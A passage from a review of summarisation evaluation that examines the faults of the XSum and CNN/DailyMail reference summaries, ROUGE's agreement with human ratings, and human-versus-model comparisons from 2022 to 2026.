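Low overlap can mean that an article reports something new, or that the editor phrased the reference oddly or picked a minor detail, which no model would be likely to match. Choubey and colleagues treat low overlap as a sign of novel content, but their partition can't separate these cases because it uses only the reference's wording. ROUGE-2 also scores summaries against that wording, so a stock phrase both raises a reference's overlap and makes it easier to match. A recurring notice such as "All images are copyrighted." belongs in the most similar subset, and a model that writes it gets a perfect score for reproducing a convention.

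The experiments with equal-sized training sets keep the test articles fixed and vary only the training data. On XSum's most similar subset, models trained on random samples beat models trained on capped samples by at least 6 points of ROUGE-2, so familiarity with the phrases matters. The gap between the most similar and novel subsets is much wider. The models average 22 or more on XSum and score above that average on the most similar subset, so a fivefold ratio implies a gap of at least 17 points. Repetition probably accounts for more than 6 points in the full training set, which is more repetitive than the samples. But the choice of training set changed the score on the novel subset only slightly, so much of the low score there seems to come from references that are hard to match whatever the model has trained on.

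Research on question answering reached a similar point earlier. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (2020) sorted test questions into those a model could have memorised, new questions with familiar answers, and new questions with new answers. In *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering*, Liu, Lewis and colleagues (2021) asked what makes new questions difficult. On Google search questions, a BART model answering from memory got 76.3% right when the training set contained a paraphrase of the question, and 3.4% when the question named something absent from training. A system that could consult Wikipedia passages fell only from 78.9% to 47.7%. Scores hardly changed when they replaced the unfamiliar names in the questions and passages with names from the training set, so the names were not the main obstacle. The search step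 also found a passage with the answer less often for new questions than for familiar ones, so the new questions were harder in other ways too.

A summariser receives the source text as input, like the system given the passages, so the novel subsets of summarisation corpora may be hard for reasons that have little to do with new names. No one seems to have run the same name-swapping test on these subsets.

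On XSum's novel subset, the models had their highest entity precision, meaning that they added the fewest unsupported names. If novel articles were simply harder, one would expect more errors of every kind. A more natural explanation is that routine stories, such as match reports and court cases, lead models to add the names that usually appear in them, while unusual stories don't.

"Novel" also means novel only relative to the fine-tuning references, so a model may have seen the article's subject, or the reference itself, during pretraining. *PEGASUS* reports that 15% to 20% of XSum's test references overlap heavily with documents in its web collection, far more than in the other corpora it checked. Removing those test articles changed ROUGE by no more than 1%, and for the closest matches the model's summaries differed greatly from the references. So a reference that appears in a very large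 pretraining collection seems to matter much less than a phrase that recurs during fine-tuning.

### One hundred CNN articles

Human judgements avoid the problem of odd references. Choubey and colleagues compared each capped model, using a cap of 25, with its uncapped counterpart on 100 recent CNN articles from *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (2022). The summary with more of the important passages won on relevance, the one with fewer unsupported facts won on consistency, and the rest were ties. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.64 for relevance and 0.82 for consistency.

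The last column gives the result of a sign test, calculated here from their counts. The test ignores ties and gives the probability of a split at least as uneven if each remaining article were equally likely to go either way.

| Models | Measure | Capped model better | Uncapped model better | Sign test p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, fine-tuning | consistency | 17 | 13 | 0.6 |
| XSum, BRIO | consistency | 19 | 7 | 0.03 |
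| CNN/DailyMail, fine-tuning | consistency | 7 | 2 | 0.2 |
| CNN/DailyMail, BRIO | consistency | 9 | 8 | 1.0 |
| XSum, fine-tuning | relevance | 34 | 24 | 0.2 |
| XSum, BRIO | relevance | 36 | 13 | 0.001 |
| CNN/DailyMail, fine-tuning | relevance | 30 | 29 | 1.0 |
| CNN/DailyMail, BRIO | relevance | 34 | 28 | 0.5 |

The capped model won more often in all eight comparisons, but only the XSum version of BRIO shows a clear difference. Among eight tests, one p-value of 0.03 could easily turn up by chance, but the relevance result, at 0.001, is much less likely to. The relevance result also rules out the explanation that the capped model was more consistent because its summaries included less information, since they contained more of the important information. Choubey and colleagues say that the capped fine-tuned models were more consistent on both corpora, but 17 against 13 and 7 against 2 are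 weak evidence for that.

The researchers did the annotation themselves and do not mention hiding which model wrote which summary. Counting marked passages leaves less room for bias than an overall rating, but the annotators still had to decide whether a summary contained a passage, and they knew what their method was supposed to achieve.

The XSum models were also tested on articles that differed from their training data in both date and source. They were trained on BBC stories published up to 2017 and tested on later stories from an American outlet. The test shows that the capped BRIO model does better on unfamiliar articles, which is the method's aim, but not how much it would help a user with new BBC stories. For the CNN/DailyMail models only the date was new, and the differences were small.

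The articles may also be too easy a test of remembered facts. In *Can LMs Generalize to Future Data?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out that no one had chosen them to contradict what the models had learned. They built a test set of articles that do, using BBC and CNN stories from 2020 to 2022 about politicians whose office had changed. Given a 2020 story that made clear Boris Johnson was prime minister, a PEGASUS model trained on XSum wrote "Prime Minister David Cameron". On the recent BBC stories, 61.1% of that model's summaries had unsupported content and 39.8% had outdated facts. For PEGASUS trained on CNN/DailyMail and tested on recent CNN stories, the figures were 10.2% and 3.9%. The set covers only politicians, so it overstates how often outdated facts would appear in ordinary news. The results do suggest that a sample with more articles contradicting what the models had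 learned would have shown a larger difference between the capped and uncapped XSum models.

### The caveat about clean data

The human judgements are consistent with Choubey and colleagues' warning that their results may have "limited implications" for a dataset with no artifacts to learn. On consistency, the capped version of BRIO won 12 more articles than it lost when trained on XSum, and one more when trained on CNN/DailyMail. On relevance, the margins were 23 and 6. One would expect this pattern if most of the benefit came from undoing damage from faulty references. It isn't proof, because the XSum models also had to handle a change of outlet, and a more varied training set might help more with that.

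Cheang and colleagues found that the effect of a different correction, CLIFF, also depended on the corpus, and more sharply. CLIFF trains a model to distinguish faithful summaries from unfaithful ones. It lowered the share of summaries with unsupported content from 61.1% to 41.7% on recent BBC stories, but raised it from 10.2% to 18.1% on recent CNN stories. A correction can therefore make summaries less faithful when fewer of them had unsupported content to begin with.

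SamSum should be the best test of the caveat in Choubey and colleagues' study, because people wrote its references specifically as summaries. The cap did not help there by most measures. Every capped version of BRIO had a lower average ROUGE-2 than the uncapped one, the model trained on all the pairs had the best entity recall even on the novel subset, and the remembered share showed no consistent trend. Taken at face value, these results mean that limiting repetition helps little on a corpus with fairly clean references.

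But SamSum is also 10 to 20 times smaller than the other corpora, which could produce the same result in two ways. Its 14,700 short summaries repeat few phrases, so there is little repetition to remove, and even a cap of 5 keeps more than 75% of them. A model trained on so few examples also probably suffers more from losing a quarter of them than a model trained on 200,000 would. The equal-size comparison removes the second problem. In that comparison, the capped set did best on SamSum's novel subset, as it did on the large corpora, but the capped and repetitive sets differed by only 0.24 points in average ROUGE-2, compared with 1.02 on XSum. So varied references may still help a little with unfamiliar chats, and the loss of data may hide this benefit in the other experiments.

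Cutting XSum down to a random 14,700 pairs and applying the same caps would show how much of SamSum's result comes from size. If the cap still improved entity precision on the smaller XSum, the difference between the two corpora would more likely come from their references. The reverse experiment would need a large corpus with clean references, and none of the four corpora qualifies.

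## 2022 to 2026: new reference summaries and human judges

Choubey and colleagues' human judgements covered one training method and 100 articles. Researchers have also tested the wider question of whether higher ROUGE on the old corpora has meant better summaries, by asking people to rate summaries and by replacing the scraped references with newly written ones. The first of these tests date from 2019, and most use CNN/DailyMail articles.

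### How closely ROUGE follows human ratings

These studies usually rank the same systems twice, once by ROUGE and once by human ratings, and measure the agreement with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs of systems in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Identical rankings give a τ of 1, unrelated rankings about 0, and reversed rankings −1. Without ties, the two rankings order a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs the same way, so a τ of 0.5 means they agree on three pairs out of four.

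Kryściński and colleagues collected ratings for 13 systems on 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. Five people scored each summary for relevance, consistency with the article, fluency and coherence. Rank correlations with ROUGE were between 0.27 and 0.31 on all four criteria. Pearson's correlation, which compares the scores themselves rather than their order, never exceeded 0.08. It was at most 0.05 with ten references per article, although more references should help, since a good summary that differs from one may resemble another.

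The choice of raters may explain part of this. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (*SummEval*, 2021) had five crowd workers and three experts rate the output of 16 systems for 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, and found almost no correlation between the two groups' ratings. One reference summary about the footballer Radamel Falcao ends with an invitation to click for the latest Manchester United news. The crowd workers gave it 4.4 out of 5 for relevance, and the experts gave it 2.3.

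With the experts' ratings and eleven references per article, ROUGE-1 had a τ of 0.53 for consistency, 0.52 for fluency, 0.41 for relevance and 0.25 for coherence. Even under these good conditions, ROUGE-1 put two systems in the same order as the experts' relevance ratings in only about seven pairs out of ten. The τ for consistency probably overstates how well ROUGE-1 measures it. The average length of the passages that a summary copies from its article had a higher τ for consistency, 0.65, and is calculated without the references. ROUGE-1 scores may have matched the experts' consistency ratings partly because systems that copied more made fewer errors.

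The quality of the references also affects how well ROUGE agrees with human judges. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, collected human ratings for ten language models, the fine-tuned summarisers PEGASUS and BRIO, and the references. On CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-L had a Kendall's τ of 0.72 with relevance and 0.54 with faithfulness. On XSum the figures were 0.30 and −0.27, so in more than six out of ten pairs of systems, the one with the higher ROUGE-L was rated less faithful.

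To test whether the references were responsible, Zhang and colleagues hired six freelance writers to summarise 50 articles from each corpus in about 50 words, as if for a newsletter. Three writers worked on each article. For XSum they received the whole BBC story, including the opening sentence that the corpus removes. ROUGE-L's correlation with faithfulness on XSum became much more positive when Zhang and colleagues recomputed the scores against these summaries. The scoring method was the same, so the scraped references must have caused most of the problem.

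### What readers think of the scraped references

As early as 2020, people in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* significantly preferred an article's first three sentences to its CNN/DailyMail reference. They rated the opening at least three points higher in 20 of 143 cases, and the reference higher by a similar margin in only 7. In 13 of the 20 cases, the reference left out one of the article's key points. The paper's explanation, like Reiter's, is that highlights rely on the headline.

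*Learning by Semantic Similarity Makes Abstractive Summarization Better* (2020) compared references with summaries from BART fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail. After excluding the fastest respondents, it used ratings from 94 crowd workers on 50 articles. BART averaged 3.10 on a scale of 1 to 4, and the references averaged 2.81. The largest gap was in relevance, at 3.12 against 2.68. The reference for one article, about the model Alessandra Ambrosio fronting a fashion retailer's campaign, opens with "Mother-of-two, 34" and never names her.

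A model can write better summaries than the ones it learned from. The paper attributes this to pretraining, in which BART learned to write complete, readable sentences before it saw any highlights. Another likely reason is that searching for the most probable text keeps faults found in only a minority of references out of the output.

Zhang and colleagues' ratings show the same pattern on both corpora. The table gives the share of ratings in which a judge called the summary faithful, and average scores out of 5 for coherence and relevance.

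| Summaries | CNN/DailyMail: faithful | Coherence | Relevance | XSum: faithful | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scraped references | 84% | 3.20 | 3.94 | 37% | 4.13 | 3.00 |
| PEGASUS, fine-tuned | 97% | 3.93 | 4.38 | 57% | 4.73 | 3.85 |
| BRIO, fine-tuned | 94% | 3.94 | 4.40 | 58% | 4.68 | 3.89 |
| Instruction-tuned GPT-3, prompt only | 99% | 4.15 | 4.60 | 97% | 4.41 | 4.28 |

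On XSum, the fine-tuned models were more faithful than their references but far less faithful than a model that was only prompted. GPT-3 could also learn to be unfaithful from a few examples. When Zhang and colleagues put five XSum pairs in its prompt, the share of faithful summaries fell from 97% to 77%.

Annotators rated the freelance writers' summaries much higher than the scraped ones. Across both corpora, they judged the freelancers' summaries faithful 93% of the time and gave them average scores of 4.39 for coherence and 4.26 for relevance. GPT-3's summaries did about as well, at 98%, 4.26 and 4.40. When annotators directly compared summaries of equal length, they liked the two equally as a group, but individuals had consistent preferences and hardly agreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement). One annotator, who had also written summaries for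 the study mostly in their own words, preferred GPT-3's summaries 57% of the time, even though those copied much more from the articles.

### Which gains readers notice

The expert ratings in *SummEval* make it possible to check whether higher scores on the CNN/DailyMail leaderboard came with better summaries. The table lists four systems with their ROUGE-1 scores against the original references.

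| Summaries | ROUGE-1 | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original references | – | 3.26 | 3.77 |
| Lead-3 | 39.9 | 4.16 | 4.14 |
| See and colleagues' network | 39.2 | 3.29 | 3.55 |
| BanditSum | 41.4 | 3.28 | 3.81 |
| T5, a pretrained model | 44.8 | 4.00 | 4.23 |

T5 scored 5.6 ROUGE-1 points higher than See and colleagues' 2017 network, and the experts also rated it about 0.7 points higher for both coherence and relevance. BanditSum scored 1.5 ROUGE-1 points higher than Lead-3, but the experts rated it well below Lead-3. One reason is that BanditSum picks sentences from different parts of the article, which often don't follow on from each other, whereas Lead-3 takes the first three sentences, which do. T5 scored nearly five points higher than Lead-3, but the experts rated it slightly higher for relevance and slightly lower for coherence. So a gain of about five points could mean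 a large improvement or almost none, depending on the baseline.

BRIO had higher ROUGE scores than PEGASUS, but in Zhang and colleagues' ratings its coherence and relevance were within 0.05 points of PEGASUS's on both corpora, and its faithfulness differed by no more than three percentage points.

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, help to explain this. They built RoSE, a collection of 22,000 human annotations of summaries by 28 systems on CNN/DailyMail, XSum and SamSum. Instead of asking for an overall score, they split each reference into small facts and had three crowd workers check which of them a summary contained. A reference that says "Mayor Ann Lee has opened a new bridge in Leeds" might yield four facts: Ann Lee opened a bridge, she is the mayor, the bridge is new, and it is in Leeds. "The mayor has opened a new bridge in Leeds" would then match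 two of the four and score 0.5. Another version of the score multiplies this by

exp(min(0, (1 − |s|/|r|)/α)),

where |s| and |r| are the lengths of the summary and the reference in words, and α controls the strength of the penalty for exceeding the reference's length. Agreement between annotators was about 0.75, well above the 0.49 that crowd workers had reached in *SummEval*.

On 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, BART's summaries contained 36.7% of the reference facts and BRIO's contained 42.9%, so BRIO's ROUGE gain came at least partly from including more of the references' content. But when annotators rated the summaries against the article, without a reference, BART averaged 3.52 out of 5 and BRIO 3.49. BRIO had become better at predicting what CNN and *Daily Mail* editors put in their highlights, and this didn't raise its ratings.

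Another possibility is that readers do value it, but the studies were too small to show this. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues estimated the chance that a comparison of reference facts would detect a true difference between two systems. For systems one or two points apart in ROUGE-1 recall, it was about 20% with 100 articles and 50% with 500. With the 50 to 100 articles typical of human evaluations, the chance reached 80% only if the systems were more than five points apart. Many published gains were smaller than that, so the papers' own human evaluations could rarely have confirmed or refuted them. However, BRIO was rated slightly below BART, so a larger sample would show a benefit only if it reversed that order.

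### Judging against the article or the reference

Human judges have biases too. For the 12 fine-tuned systems on CNN/DailyMail, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues also collected ratings from people who saw the summaries but not the articles. These people could not know whether a summary was accurate or covered the main points, yet their average ratings of the systems correlated at 0.93 with those of people who had the article. Both sets of ratings also rose with summary length (correlations of 0.83 and 0.88). Annotators with the article seem to have rated largely by general impression, which favoured longer summaries.

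Ratings of similarity to the reference had a correlation of −0.25 with ratings against the article, although both are meant to measure whether a summary covers the important content. ROUGE-1 had a τ of 0.84 with the reference-based ratings and −0.21 with the article-based ones. It therefore measures closeness to the reference fairly well, and the disagreement is over whether a good summary should be close to a CNN/DailyMail reference.

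This disagreement became obvious with GPT-3. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett compared it with BRIO and with T0, which had been trained on many tasks, including summarising CNN/DailyMail and XSum articles. They told GPT-3 only to summarise each article in a given number of sentences. To avoid articles that GPT-3 might have been trained on, they used 100 CNN and 100 BBC stories published between March and June 2022. Three people read each article and picked the best and worst summaries, by whatever standard they would apply when browsing the web. The table shows their majority votes alongside ROUGE-L on 500 older test articles from each corpus.

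| System | CNN, best | CNN, worst | ROUGE-L on CNN | BBC, best | BBC, worst | ROUGE-L on XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRIO | 36% | 24% | 31.4 | 20% | 56% | 41.0 |
| T0 | 8% | 67% | 28.5 | 30% | 29% | 35.8 |
| GPT-3 | 58% | 9% | 24.7 | 57% | 15% | 20.6 |

On the BBC stories, readers ranked the models in exactly the reverse of their ROUGE order. The two columns come from different articles, but a gap of 20 points is far too large for that to explain. Training on the same datasets may be the cause, since T0 beat GPT-3 on ROUGE-1 for CNN, the *Daily Mail* and XSum, which it had trained on, but lost to it on Newsroom, which it had not.

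The XSum version of BRIO was trained only on articles without their opening sentences. When given whole articles, it wrote very poor output about 30% of the time, such as "All images: Strule Shared Education Campus" for a report on a delayed school project. In these cases, Goyal, Li and Durrett looked for a better summary among BRIO's lower-ranked candidates. If there was none, they deleted the article's first sentence and tried again. Annotators still often chose BRIO's summaries of BBC stories as the worst because of misleading or incorrect information.

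GPT-3's sentences were longer than BRIO's, which may have won it some votes, given the bias towards length. Length cannot be the whole explanation, because in Liu, Fabbri and colleagues' experiment GPT-3's and BART's summaries both averaged 69.5 words, and GPT-3's were still rated higher against the article (3.76 to 3.52). GPT-3's summaries also contained the smallest share of the reference facts among the four systems compared, at 26.8%. In Goyal, Li and Durrett's study, the three readers unanimously chose GPT-3 for fewer than 30% of the articles, so its lead is clear on average but weak for any single article.

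Automatic checkers that need no reference did not solve the problem. On CNN articles, the DAE checker gave GPT-3 a lower factuality score than BRIO (0.67 to 0.76), though Goyal, Li and Durrett rarely found factual errors in GPT-3's summaries. In their view, DAE and FactCC reward the style of the old corpora because both checkers learned from reference summaries as examples of faithful text. Several studies of noise correction rely on these two checkers, so their reported gains are less certain.

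### Rankings that change with the reference

ROUGE rankings can change with the choice of reference, even when all the references are good. Each of the 100 *SummEval* articles has its original CNN/DailyMail reference and ten written by crowd workers. *References Matter* (2025) drew one reference per article at random, ranked 20 systems by ROUGE, and repeated this 100 times. The average τ between the rankings was 0.51 for ROUGE-1 and 0.56 for ROUGE-2, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Switching between two equally plausible sets of references thus changed the order of about one pair of systems in four.

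Measures that compare meaning were more stable. BERTScore averaged 0.79, and BLEURT, which was trained on human ratings, averaged 0.86. ROUGE needed five to ten references per article to be as stable as BERTScore was with one. CNN/DailyMail, XSum and WikiHow all have one reference per article.

The rankings are unstable because people summarise the same article differently. When *References Matter* scored each human summary against the others for the same article, the best and worst differed by about 35 points of ROUGE-1 on average. A gain of one or two points on a single-reference test is small by comparison. Averaging over thousands of articles removes some of this variation, so the rankings would be more stable on a full test set than on the study's 100 articles. But averaging does not remove a habit that the reference writers share, such as leaving out what the headline says.

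*References Matter* also scored the original CNN/DailyMail references against the crowd workers' ten, as if a system had written them. By the measures that count shared words, they did worse than every system's output, with one exception, even though most of the 16 systems from 2017 to 2019 had learned from such references. BERTScore rated the originals close to recent language models, and BLEURT rated them above almost all of the older systems but below the language models. Some of their poor result under ROUGE therefore reflects wording rather than content, because terse highlights share few words with a summary that stands on its own.

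### Human writers against the models of 2026

By 2024 the usual conclusion was that language models summarised news about as well as paid writers did, and better than the references. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, reached a different one. They compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5, which they ran between March and May 2026. They used five collections:

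- CNNSum, which has no connection with CNN and pairs serialised Chinese web novels with editors' synopses.
- SciNews, research papers with news articles about them.
- DiverseSumm, groups of news stories about the same event.
- VISTA, recorded research talks with the abstracts of the papers.
- EurLexSum, EU legislation with official summaries in 24 languages.

Three people read each source text and six anonymous summaries of it, scored each summary on four qualities and ranked the six. Across 1,820 texts, they ranked the human summary above a given model's 66% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. Human summaries led on informativeness and faithfulness by 0.17 to 0.51 points out of 5, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 led on coherence by 0.13 to 0.25.

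These results can both hold because the two groups of studies compared different things. Most of the human summaries that lost to models in 2022 and 2023 were scraped highlights and opening sentences, with the faults described above. When Zhang and colleagues replaced them with summaries by freelance writers, the writers and GPT-3 did about equally well. The tasks also differed. A person has little room to outdo a competent model in a 50-word summary of a news story, and Zhang and colleagues suspected that evaluation of single news articles was reaching its limits. Condensing a novel's story arc or an EU regulation requires far more selection and reorganisation.

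The human summaries in *References Matter* support this reading. Three master's students compared one-sentence summaries of 48 short texts in 12 genres, written by five people and four models, including Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o. People averaged 4.22 out of 5 for relevance, and the models averaged between 4.07 and 4.26. The human writers followed detailed guidelines, so the references were good, but the task was short and the models scored about as well.

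Another explanation, from Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, is that earlier studies asked for one overall preference and readers confused fluency with content. This is probably a minor factor, because their own win rates come from an overall ranking and human-written summaries still came first. However, the judges scored informativeness and faithfulness before ranking, which may have drawn their attention to content. The choice of judges could also matter. Of 787 applicants, only the 167 whose scores agreed with those of subject experts took part. This should make the ratings more careful, but it would also favour whatever style the experts preferred.

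The 2026 result is encouraging evidence that reference summaries can be a usable standard. A model that came closer to these human summaries would be improving at something readers value, which was not true when BRIO came closer to the CNN/DailyMail highlights.

### Leaked test articles

Any article published online before a language model's training cutoff may be in its pretraining data, together with its highlights or opening sentence. CNN/DailyMail and XSum stories date from 2017 or earlier, and Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues think many models have probably seen both corpora. A model could recite part of a reference, which would raise its ROUGE score without any summarising, or add facts it learned about the event that the article leaves out.

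There is little evidence that leakage has raised scores much. GPT-3 may have seen the XSum test set, but its ROUGE-2 score there was only 7.6, against 26.0 for BRIO, so it was evidently not reproducing the reference summaries. Goyal, Li and Durrett found no difference in quality between its summaries of old and new articles. *References Matter* found no sign of memorisation in newer models either, but it did not include a controlled test. A model fine-tuned on XSum might be more likely to reproduce a memorised opening sentence than one following a general instruction, because fine-tuning trains it to produce that kind of sentence.

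New references for old articles remove the first effect but not the second, since the model may still have read other reports of the same event. Fresh articles remove both until models are trained on them. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues tested the first effect by paying 81 people to write 120 new summaries, 24 for each collection, without AI tools. If the models had been imitating references they had seen, their deficit should be larger against the new ones. It was larger for both informativeness and faithfulness in all five collections, but only by 0.03 to 0.09 points. The new writers were also given the same instructions as the models, which the original writers had never seen, and this could explain such a small change.

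### What the old corpora are still for

Researchers still use CNN/DailyMail and XSum, though it is hard to say how much. Huang and colleagues tested their method on both in 2025. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues still list them among the widely used benchmarks in 2026, but chose five other collections for their own study. The scoring has changed less than the models. *References Matter* surveyed summarisation papers from three main conferences in 2023 and 2024 and found that 79% used ROUGE and 44% used BERTScore. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues counted 110 summarisation papers at the main language-processing venues in 2020 and 278 in 2025.

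Reiter objects to more than the quality of the references. He wants evidence that systems do well on real summarising tasks, where someone needs the summary, as a doctor needs a record of a consultation. Better ROUGE scores and crowd workers' preferences don't provide that evidence. Zhang and colleagues reach a similar view. They found that their annotators' preferences were mostly a matter of taste, so they suggest tying evaluation to particular applications, where it is clearer what the user wants. The clinical studies of hospital summaries take this approach.

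The old corpora may still have uses. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues propose using CNN/DailyMail for a narrower task with stated requirements, such as a maximum length, and for studying metrics that compare summaries with references. A news site that wants highlights beside its stories has good reason to train on highlights, and Zhang and colleagues accept that incoherent bullet points may be no problem there. XSum is harder to defend. Goyal, Li and Durrett call it largely unsuitable for training summarisers meant for realistic use, since real users' articles aren't missing their first sentence.

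For research on noise, however, XSum's faults are the reason to keep using it. Audits have documented them in detail, and the corpus is so large that researchers can filter it heavily and still have tens of thousands of pairs. A method meant to correct for faulty references needs such a corpus for training, and the freelance writers' summaries of some of the same articles provide a cleaner test.
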